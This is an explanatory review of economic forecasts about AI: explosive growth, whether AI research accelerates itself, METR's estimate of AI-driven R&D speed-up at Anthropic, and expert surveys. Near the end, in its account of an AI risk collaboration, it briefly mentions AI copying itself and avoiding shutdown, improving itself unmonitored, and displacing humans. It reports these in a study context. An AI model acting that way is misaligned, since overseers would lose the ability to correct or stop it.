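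The need for physical work is a stronger objection. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, for free, output would get a one-time boost of only 18 percent at σ = 0.3. If all the displaced office workers took physical jobs, the one-time gain would be about 48 percent under the same production function. Few would find that switch easy, since unemployed people seldom move between cognitive and other work.

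Explosive growth thus needs robots as well as chatbots, and AI Frontiers notes that robots still struggle to fold laundry. Restrepo avoids this difficulty by assuming that computers can control whatever machines a job needs. Trammell and Korinek argue that automating the factories that make machines would be enough for the stock of machines to grow rapidly. But consumption would grow rapidly only if σ between machines and people in making consumer goods were at least 1, and the estimates are below 1.

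Energy and materials will eventually limit growth, but probably not at first. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth. In one of their examples, land earns 5 percent of income and machines do all the work. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year then produces growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when people do the work. Korinek and Suh assume that technology does not improve, and in their version a fixed resource eventually stops growth.

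The sunlight that reaches the earth carries about five thousand times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew in step with an economy expanding by 30 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 32 years. An energy limit would therefore allow two or three decades of explosive growth but not a century of it. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, which GATE represents by making rapid expansion more expensive.

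The last objection is that growth has been steady for so long. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desk computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2 percent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) again attributes this to weak links, since computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

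Jones and Tonetti's own accounting weakens the objection. If American firms had used machines only for the tasks they had already automated by 1950, later TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Growth was steady because firms kept extending machines to new tasks at a fairly steady pace, and that pace may not continue. Trammell and Korinek add that steady growth is recent. World economic growth sped up sharply with the Industrial Revolution, and for most of human history population growth accelerated too, because more people produced more food, which supported more people.

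Trammell and Korinek found no marked change up to 2025 in the signs that should precede an acceleration, including growth itself and the share of investment going to computers. They warn that these figures might barely change before an explosion that began in AI research. An explosion that came through the wider economy would be easier to see coming. If machines began to take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about three times the rate since 1950, growth at σ = 0.5 would already be near 10 percent.

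## Will AI research accelerate itself? AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology

Explosive growth in the wider economy would need robots, power stations and regulatory approval. AI research mainly needs computers and skilled people, so AI could speed it up much earlier. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. When this loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more chips or human researchers, economists call it a *software intelligence explosion*.

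The two best-known positions on whether AI research will accelerate itself both appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, and *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that its effects will spread gradually, as those of earlier technologies did.

### From automated coders to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Its *Takeoff Forecast*, the calculation behind the scenario, starts with a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.

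The forecasters then estimate how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next with better software and no extra training compute, and how many times faster the work goes with AI's help. Suppose people would need 4 years for one step and 20 years for the next. If AI makes research 5 times faster during the first step and 25 times faster during the second, each takes about ten months, so progress doesn't slow down even though the problems get much harder.

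In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that the team centred the scenario on 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely year for the intelligence explosion. But Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

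### Invention, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer a slightly different question in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In slides of the same title, based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it and from the adoption of those products. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps. Later, people adapt their habits and organisations to the technology. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

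Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be cautious about using AI where mistakes are dangerous, which could delay its full effects by decades. They also argue that AI progress itself has speed limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI 2027 side, rejects both claims.

A software intelligence explosion would directly speed up only invention. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong about the speed of research but right about the economy, if hospitals and banks took as long as ever to adopt what the laboratories produced.

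In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, and that its economic impact would be at least comparable to the internet's. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, and that governments should prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. They still disagreed about what happens once AI automates AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will then accelerate rapidly.

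The AI 2027 forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. In November 2026, the group revised its forecasts again after new evidence of a large early speed-up. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, at which point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

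Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their essay more than they have revised it. A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, compares the essay with AI 2027 and explains why a middle ground between them is hard to find.

### The research production function

Economists describe AI research with an equation like the one they use for factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this version, divided here by A to give a growth rate:

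growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ−1) × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power researchers use for experiments, and L is research labour. F combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how the difficulty of finding ideas changes. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

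The loop enters through L. Once AI can fully replace a human researcher,

L = human researchers + A × K_run / c

where K_run is the compute available for running AI researchers and c is the compute one of them needed at the start. If the algorithms become twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and research labour. This σ works in the same way as the elasticity between tasks in the whole economy, but it is a different quantity.

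| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in F |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, additional AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips, so growth can keep accelerating if their number rises faster than ideas get harder to find. When σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the number of experiments the chips allow. Growth could then accelerate forever only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

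### How fast ideas get harder to find

For σ above 1, economists often write the condition as λ / (1 − φ) > 1. The left side, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort to date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of this number. The last column applies them to a simple case in which AI does all the research, chips never limit it and no work is duplicated.

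| Basis of the estimate | Returns | Range | Time for each further doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15 percent longer than the last |
| Mostly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4 percent shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11 percent shorter |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13 percent shorter |
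| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28 percent shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the last range excludes values below 1. The size of the estimate also matters. If the first doubling takes six months, the model reaches infinite efficiency after about four and a half years with returns of 1.2, and after less than two years with returns of 1.89. These figures only mark where the model breaks down, but they suggest how long people would have to react.

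### One set of companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed when pay rose relative to the price of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and firms respond by doubling compute per employee, σ is 1.

Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Under this assumption, the number of such experiments the company can run matters, rather than its raw computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without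 additional experiments.

The same facts about a company can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to pay, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much research compute per employee. That strong response to a lower price gives a σ of 2. But suppose the company's largest models also became 100 times bigger. Each employee can then run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs 10 times as much relative to pay. The company bought the same number of experiments per employee despite the higher price, which gives a σ of 0.

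Choosing between the versions is hard. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the second version depends heavily on a guess that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. Whitfill and Wu based this on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The fixed ratio sets the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the data can't show companies running more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

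The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. The condition for an explosion is much harder to meet below 1, although the margin of error includes values above 1.

### How high is the ceiling?

A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration in this model but can still allow a very large speed-up. The table assumes that compute and labour have equal weight in F, λ is 1, and research compute stays fixed.

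| σ | Maximum speed-up from labour alone | Labour needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Unlimited |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 7.5 times as much |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 4.9 times as much |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 4.2 times as much |
| 2.58 | No maximum | 3.2 times as much |

At σ = 0.75, research could go at most eight times as fast as before. More chips raise this limit in proportion, and a larger weight for labour also raises it.

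AI researchers have argued about the question this table addresses without using σ. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubling overall AI progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5 times. The AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times. Redwood Research reads a statement by Anthropic as implying about 40 times, and is very sceptical of it. With equal weights, these three figures correspond roughly to σ of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.51. The comparison is loose, because faster workers are more useful than additional ones and AI progress also comes from larger training runs. Still, a fairly small disagreement about σ is enough to explain an eightfold disagreement about the labour speed-up required.

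People who expect a high ceiling argue that good researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully and test ideas on small models before trying them on large ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at full size, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Whitfill and Wu start from an AI that can fully replace a researcher, while Tadepalli models the period when AI is still taking over research tasks one by one. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold back the rest. The compute AI needs for each task must also fall quickly enough, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks and does less on each.

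He estimates the second condition by dividing one growth rate by another. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient a year, while the leading companies' research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms,

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

which is just above the required 1. For the first condition he uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling would take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. After leaving out the gains that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets 3.45, well above 1.

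When Tadepalli varied the inputs within the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest. His model also leaves out experiments, so a shortage of compute for them would make an explosion less likely than in his simulations.

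Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study a wider loop in their 2026 working paper *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* As Tadepalli describes it, the paper treats AI as one sector of an economy in which advances in one sector spill over into others. A software loop that would fade without outside help might keep going if AI also improved chip design, because better chips would allow more experiments. This would take longer than a software explosion because manufacturing the chips takes time.

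### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the research done. In a discussion that METR's Thomas Kwa started on the forum LessWrong, one suggested explanation for the additional code was that people can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

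Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because few people answered and partly because people judge such speed-ups badly. One reason for this caution is METR's own trial, in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI while working more slowly.

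Tests of specific skills are more informative. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Tasks like this suit AI because they have a fixed goal and an automatic score.

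Claude does less well at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a better next step. A version of Claude, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

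By September 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to company-published figures reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each day of human work in August, but people still set the priorities and judged the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning. None of these figures directly measures how much faster research goes, because an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

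### Twice as fast, but why?

METR tried to measure the speed of research itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

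The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of it, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times.

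Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's own researchers consider it very uncertain.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before they answer. nostalgebraist points out that the faster progress came mainly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress has roughly doubled once, so Anthropic's later speedup could come from the same change in training methods.

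If that is right, AI's share of the acceleration is much smaller than METR thinks. METR agrees that other causes probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI now causes most of it. The public scores are consistent with both explanations.

If METR is right, additional research labour has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is above the table's ceiling for σ = 0.3. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so software research must have sped up by more than 1.7 times. If software accounts for 46 percent of progress, the share Tadepalli uses for METR's time horizons, software research must have become about 2.5 times as fast. With equal weights for compute and labour, σ would then have to be at least 0.57.

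Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims some economists have endorsed about compute bottlenecks, because it came from more labour. He thinks a shortage of compute could still slow research later, which he always considered more plausible. Many algorithmic improvements may also work only on larger models, and would stop coming if training runs stopped growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration within the next year.

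Davidson also argues that sceptics can't dismiss the faster progress altogether. If AI didn't cause it, progress became easier, which suggests that the returns to research are higher than people thought. This raises the chance of an explosion once AI takes over the research. nostalgebraist's explanation would weaken this argument if the gain from reasoning training came from a single discovery that companies can't repeat.

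### Observations that would separate the views

A self-reinforcing loop and a one-time improvement look the same at first. After a one-time improvement, the index would rise in a steeper straight line, whereas a strong loop would keep bending the line upwards while the number of chips grew at its usual pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Another year of data would therefore test her extrapolation, but not the slower explosions that returns just above 1 would produce.

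Doubling the speed takes between 3.2 and 4.9 times as much labour for every σ from 0.75 to 2.58, so we can't tell from the present speed-up whether there is a ceiling of eight times or no ceiling. A fourfold speed-up of software research with fixed compute would rule out σ below about 0.67, again assuming equal weights. If the speed-up levelled off at two or three times while companies used ever more AI labour, the most likely explanation would be a low σ.

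Other companies can help test nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI has already had its jump from reasoning training, and its researchers now use agents heavily. If agents are what sped up Anthropic, OpenAI's models should start to improve faster a second time.

An experiment would give a cleaner estimate of σ than records of what companies bought. A laboratory could randomly give some research teams more compute and others more AI agents, then compare how much each group achieved. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials of this kind. Tadepalli would prioritise measuring how quickly leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, because in his model that rate alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion.

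Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy requires different evidence. Even a tenfold speed-up inside AI companies could leave the rest of the economy changing slowly if, for example, hospitals still took ten years to adopt a new tool. Researchers could measure how long it takes, once a model can do a job reliably, for half of the relevant employers to use it for that job. If this delay stayed the same for each new generation of models, faster invention would reach the economy no sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

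## Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Forecasters can disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to change the economy by different amounts. The economist Tom Cunningham thinks forecasters mostly expect different AI. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote in 2025. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote that sentence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* but conclude the opposite, based on a survey.

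### What the published forecasts assume

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that few economic forecasts allow for strong AI, and named GATE as the most explicit exception. Cunningham's evidence is a list of forecasts ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to GATE's 30. Most of the economists on the list estimated what AI could do at the time and assumed no further progress.

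Several forecasts also repeat earlier judgements about AI, so they are less independent than they look. According to Cunningham's summaries, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe, a gain of about 1 percent over five years, uses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, profitable automation and labour savings. A euro-area forecast published by the European Central Bank uses Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements based its productivity boost of 1.5 percentage points a year on Goldman Sachs and on Baily and colleagues.

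The figure at the top of the list is not a personal prediction either. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

This supports Cunningham, but a list of published models can't show what sober economists would forecast if they expected AI to do most human work soon. Acemoglu's remark that very large gains would need "something close to AGI" fits Cunningham's account. Learning whether other economists think the same way requires asking them about the same future AI.

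### Growth forecasts for the same AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

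- **Slow.** AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and reviews research literature as well as a capable PhD student.
- **Moderate.** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

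AI has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions cover what AI can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US economic growth, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming rapid progress.

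| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

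No group's median growth forecast is close to explosive growth, even when respondents are asked to assume AI that outperforms people at most work. The forecasts for jobs are similarly moderate. The median economist expects 6 percent unemployment in 2030 under rapid progress, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

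### Splitting the spread into four parts

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the spread in these forecasts comes from different views about AI's progress. They used *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, because it can be divided into parts that add up to the whole. For economists' growth forecasts, the calculation works like this:

1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for rapid AI. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three.
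2. From these curves and the economist's probability for rapid AI, they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating those two scenarios as one.
3. They pooled all the curves. This is like drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve, over and over. The growth rates drawn for 2025–29 have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.
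4. They divided the variance of the draws into the four parts below.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7 percent | 75.3 percent | 56.7 percent |
| Different forecasts for the same scenario | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent | 39.7 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9 percent | 5.0 percent | 3.5 percent |
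| Different probabilities for the scenarios | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.2 percent |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do is about fifty times as large as disagreement about which level will arrive. Economists' own uncertainty is much larger than either kind of disagreement, so the typical economist is less sure of the answer than the gap between two economists' best guesses would suggest.

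The method doesn't guarantee this result. In the study's made-up example, one forecaster gives rapid AI a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Here the difference between scenarios accounts for 89 percent of the variance, and different probabilities alone account for 11 percent.

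### Do the two findings conflict?

The real survey gives a different answer from the example because economists expect rapid AI to change growth so little. The spread in forecasts caused by different probabilities depends on how far apart the probabilities are and how much growth differs between scenarios. The published shares imply that economists on average expect rapid AI to raise growth by about one percentage point, so moving its probability from 5 to 50 percent changes their overall forecast by less than half a point.

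If every economist instead believed rapid AI would add 20 points to growth, the same differences in probability would cause 400 times as much variance. Disagreement about AI would then be roughly seven times as large as disagreement about economics. So Cunningham could be right about people who expect strong AI to transform the economy, and Karger and colleagues could be right about economists who don't.

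The two findings also cover different ranges of opinion. Half of the economists' overall forecasts for 2025–29 lie between 2 and 3 percent, whereas Cunningham wants to explain a gap between 0.07 and 30 percent. Karger and colleagues limited the effect of extreme forecasts by capping growth at 10 percent in the pooled curves. Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who answered a related survey, predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a range from 11 to 85 percent, all of which would count as 10 percent under the cap.

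The second row of the table may also include some disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that barely exceeds the moderate description while another pictures AI far beyond it. If they forecast 3 and 8 percent, the calculation counts the difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

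If respondents share the assumption, it doesn't add to the disagreement, but it means that some of them were forecasting growth for weaker AI than the scenario describes. Physical work is one of the main bottlenecks on growth, so AI without good robots should produce much less growth.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios matters less. Economists disagree widely about which of the two is more likely, and the calculation counts this as disagreement within a scenario. But their median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points, so separating the scenarios would, by a rough estimate, move only one or two of the 16 percentage points from economics to AI.

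The probabilities themselves are a little hard to interpret because Karger and colleagues asked respondents to predict a panel's judgement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts that used similar scenarios, did the same. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that LEAP asked what a panel would say about AI in 2030, which differs from asking how likely a scenario is. Someone certain that AI will land on the border between the moderate and rapid scenarios might still answer 50 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the researchers changed their report in response. It now gives the average expert's view as a prediction that 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

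Still, there is direct evidence that economists' growth forecasts don't depend much on how fast they expect AI to improve. Economists in a February 2026 LEAP survey gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice the figure in Karger and colleagues' sample, but the median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5 percent in both groups. Within Karger and colleagues' sample, economists forecast slightly higher growth if they thought rapid progress was more likely than most of the sample did, but their forecasts overlapped a lot with the others'.

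Experts disagree more about AI itself than about economic growth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers subjects such as AI's electricity use and its progress in mathematics. Across all its questions, disagreement between experts makes up about half of the variation, compared with about 16 percent for economists' growth forecasts. Forecasters of growth can all start from a long, steady record that has no equivalent for AI.

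### Why very capable AI means only 3.5 percent

Economists who forecast growth of 3.5 percent with rapid AI still consider it important. In that scenario, they expect the American economy in 2050 to be 25 percent larger than in their overall forecast, a difference as large as its growth since 2016. They also expect only 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025, and workers' share of output to fall from 55 to 45 percent.

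Economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for not expecting faster growth. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, lists other reasons, including an ageing population, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to cause scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

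Economists' growth forecasts are modest partly because they expect people to leave the workforce. If AI advances rapidly, they expect output per worker to grow by 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, half a percentage point faster than total output.

The forecast periods also matter. The first forecast covers 2025 to 2029, before rapid AI has fully arrived, so it shows little about what such AI would do. The second covers only 2045 to 2049, so an economist who expected a boom in the 2030s that ended by 2045 could truthfully answer 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues estimated GDP in 2050 by drawing a straight line between the two forecasts, which leaves out any such boom.

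Without an earlier boom, the forecast implies very slow adoption. In the weak-links model with σ = 0.5, output per worker grows by about twice the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth of 4 percent therefore means that machines take over 2 percent of those tasks a year, a pace at which halving the work left to people takes 34 years. Yet in this scenario AI has been able to do most of that work as cheaply and reliably as people since 2030. GATE assumes much weaker barriers to adoption. In Cunningham's summary of it, growth is 12 percent or more once AI has taken over 30 to 40 percent of tasks.

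Delays of that length are possible, since laws, investment and habits can hold firms back. But respondents may also have kept their forecasts close to past growth because the survey displayed it prominently, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes two tendencies among economists that would have the same effect. They treat the steady growth since the Second World War as the safest basis for a forecast, and they prefer simple models built on observable data, which largely leave out abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

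Some economists may not have thought the scenario through. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that in two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Once he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas". If other economists have also neglected the question, some of what the survey counts as disagreement about economics would shrink as they thought about it more.

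### Sceptics and pessimists about catastrophe

People who study whether AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity have tried to settle a much wider disagreement by talking it through. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recruited through the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

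During the debate, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among worried participants. Many participants said the debate was not why they changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

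The organisers also asked participants to find the strongest cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. Several more years without such a demonstration would reassure the worried group.

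Yet the organisers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux for either group, so better data on jobs and productivity would probably not bring the groups much closer.

Probability theory explains part of this. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to shift them in a particular direction on average, or they would already have shifted. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent can see at most a 0.6 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 20 percent, since 0.6 percent of 20 percent is 0.12 percent. No question can look like a strong crux to that sceptic in advance, although a demonstration of dangerous AI could still change their mind a lot.

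The two groups hardly disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. Sceptics put the chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90 percent, and the worried group put it at 88 percent. This seems similar to the economists' survey, in which people accept the same assumptions about AI but expect different consequences.

The two groups agreed about "powerful AI" but disagreed about what would come after it. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. Both gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 30 percent among sceptics and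 40 percent among the worried.

The organisers traced much of the remaining disagreement to broader outlooks. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. A few weeks of debate did little to change the sceptics' assumption, which is shared by economists who extrapolate from post-war growth.

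### Whose forecasts have come true?

Past forecasts offer another way to judge the two sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

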